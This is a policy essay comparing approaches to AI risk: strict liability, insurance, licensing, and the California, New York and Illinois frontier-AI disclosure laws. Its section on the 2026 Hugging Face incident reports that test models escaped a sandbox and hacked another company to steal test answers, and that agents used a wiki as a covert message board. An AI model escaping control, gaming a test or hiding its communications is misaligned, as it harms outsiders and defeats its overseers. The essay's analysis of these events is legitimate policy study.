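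Under this rule, Tyler Cowen's bank robber would still be responsible for his robbery because he intended it, and so would Matt Perault's hammer attacker for his attack. The developer would be strictly liable only where no user was guilty, which the critics' principle of punishing misuse does not cover.

Legal scholars disagree about anything broader. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use negligence for some AI harms, and strict liability, product liability or new statutes for others. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) calls across-the-board strict liability a tempting mistake.

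### The developer that cannot pay

Strict liability fails if the harm is more than the company can pay for. Weil says in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects a developer's decisions. A firm worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $500 billion of harm, for which it would certainly be held liable. The expected harm is $500 million. A $100 million precaution would halve the risk, preventing $250 million in expected harm, which is more than it costs. But the firm can lose no more than the $10 billion it has, so its expected liability is only $10 million. The firm declines the precaution because halving the risk would save it only $5 million.

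A negligence rule would not change the firm's decision. If a court counted the precaution as reasonable care, taking it would free the firm from the whole $10 million of expected liability, still far less than the precaution's $100 million cost. The firm would take the precaution voluntarily only if it had at least $100 billion to lose, or $200 billion under strict liability. Liability alone is therefore weakest against small developers with dangerous models, and critics most want to spare small developers from regulation.

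Weil's remedy is punitive damages for near misses. Courts add such damages to compensation to punish or deter. In his example, an AI system deceives people into joining a risky drug trial, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. If a jury found that using the system had also created a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk would be $2 billion, and each victim would receive $20 million on top of compensation.

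American courts would resist this. They normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and Weil concedes that no precedent bases an award on harm that never happened. His figure is 200 times the compensation, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, but a statute would not remove the constitutional limit.

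The method also works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If they were 1,000 times as common, the invented firm would expect one near miss, and an award of $500 million would charge it for the whole risk. If they were only ten times as common, the chance of a near miss would be 1 in 100, and the award would have to be $50 billion, five times what the firm is worth. Weil uses the same two ratios to explain where his proposal stops working. He also admits that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely.

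### What insurance and licensing would add

Because of these limits, Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. An insurer that had to pay for a disaster would want evidence of safety before selling a policy. Weil calls the insurer a more cautious decision-maker, which is useful when a company's leaders do not take the risk seriously.

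Suppose the invented firm is strictly liable. If an insurer covered it for the full $500 billion and charged exactly the expected loss, the precaution would cut the firm's costs by $250 million, and the firm would take it. But insurers may not sell that much cover. With a policy of $100 billion, the most that *Foom Liability* proposes, the precaution would save the firm $55 million, and the firm would still decline it. Insurance changes the firm's decision only if the firm and the insurer can together pay at least $200 billion.

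The direct cost of insurance is the premium. The firm would pay $500 million for full insurance, or $350 million with the precaution included. If its model could not earn that much, it would drop the project, as Weil intends. The cost is larger when no insurer will sell a policy, because the developer could then go ahead only if investors gave it enough capital to insure itself. Weil admits that requiring insurance is partly regulation in advance, and a critic could fairly call it a licence from an insurance company. A state agency would still have to set the minimum cover.

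Licensing works no matter how little money the developer has. An agency could refuse the hypothetical firm a permit until it bought the $100 million precaution, and society would be $150 million better off. But the agency has to know that the precaution works and is worth the price, and every applicant has to wait while it decides. Licensing also doesn't increase the compensation victims can collect if the remaining 1 in 2,000 risk comes true, because the firm still has only $10 billion.

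Weil is sceptical of licensing, for some of the same reasons as the free-market critics. He thinks regulators understand the technology less well than developers do, and that a company has little reason to improve its safeguards once it has a permit. He also thinks the rules that Congress strengthened in 1974 almost entirely stifled nuclear power. He would consider an approval system like the Food and Drug Administration's if near misses turned out to be rare. Green-Lowe, by contrast, considered the permit central from the start.

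Some problems would remain even with perfect damages and full insurance. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes a powerful open-weight model, which helps rivals catch up and pushes another laboratory to release something carelessly. No court would hold the first company liable if the second one's release caused an accident. American courts would also struggle to collect damages from a foreign developer with no assets in the United States, and governments can usually refuse to be sued.

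### If the probabilities are guesses

Critics reply that nobody knows whether the risk is 1 in 1,000, 1 in a million or zero, so these calculations make guesses look more precise than they are. Weil accepts that such risks are very hard to estimate. He answers that every policy rests on some estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury examining a system that has already failed will know more than a regulator did before its release.

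In the invented example, the precaution is worth its cost to society if the original risk was higher than 1 in 2,500. If the true risk was 1 in 10,000, the precaution would prevent only $25 million of expected harm, and an agency that required it would waste $75 million. Juries could misjudge the risk just as badly. If they judged the 0.2% risk in Weil's drug trial to be ten times higher or lower, the punitive damages would be $20 billion or $200 million.

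The objection is a serious one against licensing, punitive damages and minimum insurance requirements. It hardly affects ordinary strict liability, because courts base compensation on harm that has already happened. It also doesn't affect the complaint about developers' incentives, because a firm worth $10 billion that causes $500 billion of harm can pay at most 2% of the loss, however likely that harm was. A critic who denies that this is a problem would have to argue that harm on this scale is practically impossible, which is also a guess.

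### How both sides used the 2026 break-ins

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. OpenAI kept the models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, got out, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

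The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* says 700 agents took part in the attack. It also says OpenAI has since admitted to other incidents, in which its agents used a German wiki as a secret message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and entered a non-public Australian Medicare portal.

Weil, who now teaches at the University of Houston, saw the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as the kind of case he had been describing. If an employee had done the hacking, OpenAI would have to pay, because employers are liable for wrongs that staff commit while doing their jobs, but an AI model is not an employee. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil thinks Hugging Face would struggle to prove negligence, even though OpenAI has identified itself and explained that it weakened the safeguards, because there were good reasons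 to test the models that way. He concludes that developers should be strictly liable and should need insurance before they use a model internally. Porcaro, of Duke Law School, also cites OpenAI's breaches in arguing for strict liability.

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act also cited the incident when they introduced their bill that week, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut their models down and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act appeared on the same day but grew out of a June draft. In September, Wiener and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws called the break-in a "warning shot", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They asked the companies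 to agree on a common pace of development, with outside verification, and said the agreement would not replace legislation.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, supported the case against new laws even though his company was the victim of the attack. He said in September that the legal system for cyberattacks already works well and mainly needs enforcing and adapting. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026), in the conservative outlet Townhall, used his remarks to argue for punishing actual harm under existing law. But Delangue has not tested that legal system himself. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he did not sue OpenAI, but asked it for records of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power.

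CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, stressed that a commercial model's safety guardrails had hindered Hugging Face when it asked for help, and that a Chinese open model then provided that help. This is a good reason to give defenders access to capable models. It is less relevant to the American state laws, which let developers decide what their models refuse to do.

Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, blames the people involved more than the AI. In her reading, OpenAI disabled its own safeguards and built a poor sandbox, then described the result in terms that advertised its models. She doubts that a kill switch would fix this, and prefers incident reporting, outside audits, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to third parties.

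The break-ins are good evidence that AI agents can harm outsiders in ways nobody asked for, even before a model goes on sale. They are also a concrete example of the externality, since Hugging Face had to clean up after someone else's experiment. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the damage was limited, OpenAI had deliberately removed protections that its public models have, and we can't infer from them whether the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

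The episode also did not show that any particular bill would have prevented it. A licence required only at release would have come too late, because the model was still being tested. Strict liability might have made OpenAI more careful, but it might have changed little, because the company could easily afford to pay for this accident. Arnold and Llerena conclude that even the three state disclosure laws arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report the break-in.

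A court may soon test the claim that existing law is enough. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta accuses the company of missing or ignoring signs of earlier escapes, and that OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and wants the court to order secure testing and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. If he wins, the critics will have a strong example of existing law being applied to a frontier developer. A win would not settle whether a private victim can recover its losses, because the plaintiff is the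 state, which does not have to prove negligence in the way Hugging Face would.

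## The case for disclosure and audits, and the state laws that adopted them

A licensing agency has to judge whether a safeguard will work, and a liability rule is effective only if the defendant has enough money to pay. Disclosure laws avoid both problems by letting the developer write its own safety plan and then requiring it to follow that plan.

Supporters point out that developers know more about their models than anyone else. Developers run the tests, so they usually learn of a danger first, and they may have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it. Published plans and incident reports give legislators, customers and rival engineers something to check. If the reports show few serious problems, that is evidence against stricter laws.

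Alex Bores, the state assembly member who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, adds an argument about competition. In a passage that AEI quotes, he wrote that most developers would have to change little under the act, but none would have an economic incentive to cut corners or abandon its safety plan. A company is most tempted to drop a voluntary plan when a rival is about to release a better model, which may also be when the plan matters most.

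The weakness is that developers choose the promises they must keep, so a company with a vague plan may find it easier to obey the law than a company with a strict one.

### Why California changed course after the veto

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025) reprints Governor Newsom's message explaining his veto of SB 1047. Newsom agreed with Scott Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also thought it ignored how people would use a model and was not based on evidence about where AI was heading.

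He then set up a working group under Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency and outside evaluation, and cited as one example the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it. The report also recommended that developers report accidents so that regulators could build up evidence. People who disagree about the size of the danger can agree on this, because the evidence would help show who is right.

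SB 53 does not resolve every objection in the veto message. It has the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations, and applies regardless of whether customers use a model in a hospital or a video game. Newsom signed it anyway, plausibly because a badly drawn threshold does much less damage when developers must publish a report than when they must hold back a model.

Legislators also weakened SB 53 before they passed it. The version described in the same committee's July 2025 analysis required yearly outside audits from 2030, which left time for an auditing industry to grow. By September they had dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. The Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's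 *CA SB53* (2025).

New York followed a similar path more slowly and ended up with a law that mostly copies California's. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes Governor Hochul's response as a complete rewrite, though legislators restored some of what she had cut. She signed the act in December on the understanding that they would amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

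### What the three laws require

All three laws deal with "catastrophic risk", which they define in nearly the same words. The risk must be that a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
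- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

Information that people could easily find elsewhere does not count.

A developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP but no more than $500 million in revenue has light duties. When it releases a model, it must publish the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact it. These requirements are close to what a16z would accept under its roadmap. The developer must also report serious incidents. But the penalty clause in the final New York text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, names only large developers, and Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes California's clause the same way. A startup that missed a reporting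 deadline would be breaking the law but would not face the fines in that clause. The New York law does not cover companies that only build products on another company's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it then does, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also cover models that only the company's own staff use. If the company changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and normally send the state a confidential summary about internal use every three months. It can black out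 trade secrets. Gluck points out that neither California nor New York requires any specific test.

The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, their penalties and who checks the developer:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
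| Deadline if people face imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration by large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

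New York's registration clause is much closer to registering a company than to getting permission for a training run. It somewhat resembles a licence, in that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the clause sets no safety test. According to Gluck, a developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

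New York's law is most likely to expand through its rulemaking clause. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may consider extra reporting or publication requirements, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Critics who worry that the New York law will expand can cite this clause, although it mentions more reporting and publication, not a power to block releases.

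The Illinois audit goes further than anything in the other two laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes how it will work. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, where it fell short and whether its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

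An auditor can therefore catch a company that ignores its own plan, but is much less likely to catch one whose plan is poor, because the law does not set a maximum level of risk. Supporters of disclosure accepted this weakness to avoid a licensing system.

### The incident that the laws may not cover

Arnold and Llerena concluded that the three laws arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face. The definition of a "critical safety incident" explains why. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if somebody is killed or hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true also counts, but that means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.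 Nobody was hurt in the break-in and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so only this last category could apply, and lawyers could argue about whether it did.

Earlier drafts of both bills were broader. In July 2025, SB 53 covered any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", which would probably have included the break-in. An early print of the RAISE Act covered a model that acted without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The California committee lists SB 53's narrower definition among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

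This objection is more damaging to the state laws than most free-market objections. The case for disclosure depends on learning from accidents before a catastrophe. Most of the useful accidents will kill nobody, and outsiders can't learn from a near miss that the developer can legally keep secret.

### Three criticisms of RAISE, and the versions they addressed

Kevin Frazier, who runs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, made the most detailed legal case against the New York bill in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*. Lawfare published it on June 3, 2025, nine days before the legislature passed the act. The draft he criticized required developers to take "reasonable" precautions and banned them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It also required a yearly audit and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million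 for later ones. These details match S6953-A, an early version of the bill on the New York State Senate's website.

Frazier argued that nobody had agreed on what reasonable protection meant, so poorly trained judges would decide. He warned that a short-staffed attorney general might pursue small laboratories because large ones had better lawyers. He also argued that there were too few qualified auditors, and that several states with similar laws could each send their own. He called the bill a "tort-based liability scheme", which is misleading because the penalties went to the state and the bill did not compensate victims of an AI disaster.

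Much of this no longer applies. The final text doesn't ban unreasonably risky releases or require an audit, and its fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The attorney general now has to show that a company failed to publish something, misled the public, failed to report an incident or broke its own framework. A judge can answer those questions without deciding what counts as a safe model.

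Two of Frazier's criticisms still apply. He thought a rich laboratory might treat a $10 million fine as a cost of doing business, and the maximum for a first violation is now $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue. His second criticism, the shortage of auditors, now applies to Illinois. Latham & Watkins expects the requirements to limit the pool of candidates significantly, since financial auditors may not know AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. The delay until 2028 gives the market some time to respond, though in July 2025 California's legislators thought it would need until 2030.

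*The Wrong Fix*, an article by the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, claims that RAISE would make developers legally responsible for harms they "did not cause and could not control", and that a developer would have to prove its innocence whenever somebody misused its model. It compares this to blaming Ford when a criminal drives a Ford truck to the scene of a crime. The article is undated, but it discusses a bill that New York had not yet enacted and that used training cost as a threshold.

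The claim was wrong about S6953-A, which did not require developers to prove their innocence. Under that print, harm by another person counted against a developer only if the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely". Such harm would not count against Ford, since a criminal can drive any make of truck. The test was still open to criticism, because "easier or more likely" is a low bar for a general-purpose tool. The legislature raised that bar before passing the bill. According to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, the harm counts only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable measures could have prevented or reduced the harm.

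The enacted law is even further from the group's description, because it penalizes developers only for breaking their own duties under the act. It also leaves developers free to argue that someone else was responsible. Gluck notes that the amendments removed the "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" wording. The looser phrase that replaced it, "materially contribute", determines which risks a developer must plan for and report, but does not make the developer liable for them.

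The group also objected that training cost is a poor guide to danger, because a small team with efficient methods can build a capable model cheaply. That objection has held up better. New York has dropped the cost test but still relies on computing power and revenue. S6953-A also covered smaller models trained on the output of a frontier model, a technique called distillation, but the final definition leaves them out.

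Will Rinehart's article for AEI, dated June 11, 2025, argues that the model itself is the wrong thing to control. In his view, training a model to behave well mostly prevents accidents such as bad advice, and does little against people who want to build bombs. He cites the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that people can misuse even a "safe" model. Developers increasingly rely on protections around the model, such as content filters, human oversight and live monitoring, and Rinehart concludes that the market was already ahead of the bill. (He also used chatbots to estimate how many hours compliance would take.)

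Rinehart's article gives the fines as 5% and 15% of computing costs. Frazier had quoted the newer fixed amounts a week earlier, so Rinehart seems to have used an outdated version of the bill. He complained that a model might pass its audit and still fail a separate reasonableness test. New York has since removed both the audit requirement and the reasonableness test.

Rinehart's main argument describes the enacted law poorly. A model's size determines whether the law applies, but the duties fall on the company, and the framework covers "technical and organizational protocols". A developer that relied entirely on filters and monitoring could say so in its framework and would then have to keep them running. His argument is stronger for open-weight models. Someone who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's filters, and a law that regulates the developer's procedures can't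 do much about that after release.

Confusion about the drafts extended beyond the critics. In a generally careful comparison for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck says that RAISE requires "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk before an incident counts. That phrase appears in S6953-A but not in the final text's definition of an incident.

### Which companies endorsed which laws

The California committee lists only one frontier developer, Anthropic, among the supporters of SB 53. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless it was amended further. The committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions to reflect the latest amendments.

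OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, and both also called for a federal law. OpenAI later endorsed Illinois's SB 315, including its audit provision. In 2024, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic did not quite endorse the amended bill but said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

OpenAI's support for SB 315 is more informative than either company's support for the New York law, because the audit is a new obligation. Latham & Watkins says developers already complying with the California and New York laws will need only modest adjustments to meet most of SB 315's other requirements.

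### Private certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

In 2025, Dean Ball, who rejects government licensing of models, proposed a different use for outside auditors. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, meet its standards and undergo a yearly audit. In exchange, nobody could sue the developer in tort over harm caused by a customer's misuse of its models.

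A developer would lose the protection for recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, and it would never apply to harm from the developer's own use of a model. OpenAI could therefore still have been sued over the Hugging Face break-in. Ball also suggests that the protection could weaken or end above some level of harm, such as $500 million. The commission could withdraw a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer certified under that licence would then lose the protection too.

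Ball thinks private bodies competing for business would keep up with the technology better than a government agency would, and that several certifiers would be harder to capture than one powerful regulator. His reasoning on liability for misuse is close to Tyler Cowen's.

Developers would choose and pay their own certifiers, so a certifier that failed a major laboratory would lose a customer to a more lenient competitor. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them. The threat of losing a licence would help, but it would put only a certifier's future income at risk. One possible remedy is to require each certifier to post a large bond, which it would forfeit if it were negligent and which could help compensate victims.

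If a fraudster used a certified model to empty someone's bank account and then disappeared, the victim could not recover the loss from the developer, even if the developer's ordinary carelessness had made the fraud easy. Gabriel Weil complains that developers don't pay for the harm they cause, and for misuse that would become official policy. Protection against misuse would then depend on the quality of the private standards.

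The exchange in Ball's voluntary scheme also works only if developers fear lawsuits. Weil argues that negligence cases against them are hard to win, and if he is right, many developers would see little reason to join. Caps on damages, which a16z wants legislators to consider, would make certification even less attractive, which is awkward for anyone who supports both the caps and Ball's scheme.

California addressed private certification in two September 2026 laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Senator Jerry McNerney's original 2025 proposal for SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The 2025 text of AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, called for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

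Those were the opening versions, and the final law may differ, as it did with SB 53 and RAISE. If the final SB 813 statute includes the defence against lawsuits, California has adopted something like Ball's exchange. Otherwise, the state would be vouching for private certifiers, which may help with the shortage of trustworthy auditors but gives developers nothing in return for certification except a better reputation.

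## Whether critics misdescribed the Center for AI Policy's licensing bill

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would have let a federal agency stop a developer from releasing a model. Dean Ball's private certifiers could deny a developer protection from lawsuits but could not block a release. Neil Chilson called the draft "shocking in its authoritarianism" in Reason, and Jason Green-Lowe replied on July 8, 2024, that the article was "deeply misleading". Chilson described the agency's powers more accurately than Green-Lowe acknowledged, but he left out most of the limits on who would be subject to them.

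The full text of the draft bill was not available, so this comparison relies mainly on Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2024), a section-by-section reading by a blogger who favours regulating frontier AI. He quotes several disputed clauses and summarizes most of the others. He is not a lawyer, and he relied on Google's Gemini chatbot for some of the rulemaking sections, returning to them only after Chilson's criticism.

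### How the permits would have worked

The center first posted the draft on March 11, 2024, a month before formally announcing it. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), the draft matched one part of a 284-page action plan by Gladstone AI, which had consulted more than 45 government offices, non-profits and AI laboratories.

The draft would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an official appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Senior staff could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. Mowshowitz worried that these rules might be too harsh, but he also worried about officials moving back and forth between the agency and the industry.

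The agency would have sorted AI systems into four tiers:

- **Low concern:** less than 10^24 FLOP in the final training run. The developer had no duties.
- **Medium concern:** 10^24 FLOP or more, without meeting the test for a higher tier. The developer had to register its training plan, test the model every month, and stop training and report to the agency if the model scored 80% on any of several benchmarks.
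- **High concern:** at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or capabilities at or very near the frontier. The developer needed permits.
- **Extremely high concern:** the agency had 12 months to define this tier and 30 months to write rules for deployment.

The 10^24 threshold is a hundredth of the one in the three state laws, and about three times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Mowshowitz thought it was too low. But crossing it did not by itself require a developer to get a permit.

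Under the bill, a developer with a high-concern model would need four permits: one for its hardware, one for the training run, one for possessing the weights and one for deployment. Each permit was narrow, so a developer that substantially expanded its data centre would need another hardware permit. It would need another training permit if it added a feature not mentioned in its training application, and another deployment permit if it substantially changed the model or the group of people using it. Mowshowitz could not tell what counted as a feature, and Gemini's output suggested that a new button for clearing the chat history might be one.

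Three "AI Judges", who were human officials, would decide each application. The agency would choose them at random and give them private technical experts to consult. They would have 60 days to decide, although the draft allowed for the agency being too short of staff to meet that deadline. A developer that applied for its four permits one after another could therefore wait 240 days even if every panel met its deadline. If refused a permit, it could appeal to a board, which could consider the whole case from the start, and then to the courts.

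The judges would score each application. For a training run, they would consider how capable the developer intended the model to be, why the developer thought that was safe, whether it had a theory predicting how the model's abilities would develop, and what it would do if the prediction failed. For deployment, they would want evidence that the model was "robustly aligned" (would reliably behave as intended) and a plan for monitoring it and shutting it down. The agency could also require insurance, outside audits or limits on computing. The draft set no passing score and left the agency to write the scoring rules.

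The draft also let injured people sue developers, who would face strict, joint and several liability. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that it had published the model openly or had not foreseen the misbehaviour, though there was an exception for honest errors. Courts could add punitive damages. Mowshowitz supports civil liability for AI in principle but thought this version probably went too far.

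The bill set felony sentences of 10 to 25 years in prison for people who defied an emergency order, trained a model after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly broke a permit's conditions or knowingly lied in an application. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying for a permit was only a misdemeanour, with six months to a year in jail. Mowshowitz disliked the incentive this created, since a developer that expected a refusal would risk less by not applying.

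The bill would also let the president declare an AI emergency for up to a year, after which only Congress could extend it. During that time the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or halt frontier AI work altogether.

### The claims compared

Green-Lowe's letter is short and answers only a few of Chilson's claims. The assessments in the last column depend on how much of each clause Mowshowitz quoted or summarized.

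| Chilson's claim | Green-Lowe's reply | Mowshowitz's account of the draft | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons" | The draft explicitly exempts weather models | Weather forecasting qualifies for a fast-track form of under two pages | Both men overstate |
| Companies must get permits before developing software | Oversight covers only the most advanced and dangerous systems | Only high-concern systems need permits | Misleading without that limit |
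| Open-source projects must verify the identity of every user | They pay no application fee, and regulators must treat them fairly | Knowing customers' identities is a scoring factor for a weights permit | Overstated, but the reply mostly answers a different point |
| The administrator alone can shut down the frontier industry for six months | The powers lapse after two months without the president's approval | Covers the president's power, which lasts up to a year, and gives no figure for the administrator | Unsettled |
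| In a presidential emergency, officials can seize and destroy hardware and software | None | Officials can seize weights and limit access to hardware | Largely supported; destruction unconfirmed |
| The draft tries to exempt the administrator from the Congressional Review Act | None | It waives a waiting period and makes it easier to reissue rejected rules | Overstated, though the draft does weaken the act |
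| The draft tries to constrain review by the courts | None | Quotes a clause that does so | Accurate |
| A "one-way ratchet" makes rules hard to loosen | None | Two provisions favour stricter rules; the ratchet clause itself does not appear | Plausible, but unconfirmed |
| Trading even one covered chip without a form is a crime | None | Confirms hardware tracking, not the crime | Partly supported |
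| The agency lives on its own fines and fees | Mentions only the open-source fee exemption | Confirms application fees, without amounts | Partly supported |
| Other violations carry criminal liability | None | Lists felonies and misdemeanours | Accurate |

Green-Lowe also did not answer Chilson's complaints about raids, "proactive" investigations, compressed deadlines for appeals and the prosecution of agency employees who willfully refuse to do their duties. Mowshowitz's account settles none of them. It would be unfair to treat Green-Lowe's silence as an admission, because letters to magazines have to be brief. But he called the article deeply misleading based on three specific corrections, and only the one about the length of a shutdown might be right as he stated it.

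### Weather models, open source and the length of a shutdown

The draft listed weather forecasting among the uses for the fast-track form, along with self-driving cars, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. The two-page form is a small burden, but someone must still file it and an official must accept it. By Mowshowitz's account, it is therefore wrong to say that the draft "explicitly exempts" these uses, though he too describes the principle behind the list as exempting specialized systems.

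In practice, few weather forecasters would have needed even the form. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a leading weather model of 2023, for about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips. Running at full speed, those chips would have performed about 2 × 10^22 operations, a fiftieth of the draft's lowest threshold. The draft would therefore have treated GraphCast as a low-concern system with no duties. This is a stronger point than the one Green-Lowe made.

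The same omission weakens Chilson's claim about open source. A volunteer project below 10^24 FLOP would not have had to identify anybody. Above that line, judges deciding whether to grant a permit to possess the weights of a high-concern model would have considered whether the applicant knew who its customers were. Mowshowitz was unsure whether "customers" meant the final users or only the companies deploying the model. Chilson says the draft required each user to have a "legitimate, pro-social interest", a phrase that Mowshowitz does not mention.

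Green-Lowe's reply about application fees does not address identity checks. His point about fairness has some basis in the draft, which directed the agency to weigh the benefits of open development as well as the risks, and not to reject open-source systems automatically.

Mowshowitz thought that these instructions could not work. Once anyone can download a model's weights, the developer cannot trace its users, keep it out of countries without adequate safety laws, prevent dangerous modifications or shut it down. Users can also retrain it to remove its good behaviour. By his count, an open-weight model would completely fail five of the eight deployment factors. He concluded that a high-concern open-weight model should be illegal under any serious version of the law, and he approved of that result. Chilson could therefore have objected that the draft might have prevented anyone from publishing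 the weights of the most capable models, which is a much stronger objection than the one about identity checks.

The dispute over emergency shutdowns is harder to resolve. Chilson's six months and Green-Lowe's two could both come from the same clause, if it allowed shutdowns of up to six months but required the president's agreement after two. In that case, Chilson would have been wrong to write that the administrator could order a six-month shutdown "on his own authority". They may also have been reading different versions. One clause that Mowshowitz quotes refers to emergency powers in section 11, but he found them in section 16, which suggests that the center had renumbered the draft.

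Even if Green-Lowe was right about the two months, his correction leaves out that an emergency could last a year with the president's approval. Someone who read only the letter would probably think the draft's emergency powers were much weaker than they were.

### How far the draft limited Congress and the courts

Under the Congressional Review Act, a major new federal rule normally can't take effect for 60 days, and Congress can cancel it by passing a resolution. If Congress does so, the agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same" form without a new law.

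The draft let the administrator skip the waiting period by declaring that delay would increase a major security risk. The president can already do this for any agency's rule, by executive order, in an emergency or for national security. The draft gave that power to the administrator, whose own agency had written the rule, but Congress could still cancel the rule afterwards, so the provision was far from an exemption from congressional review.

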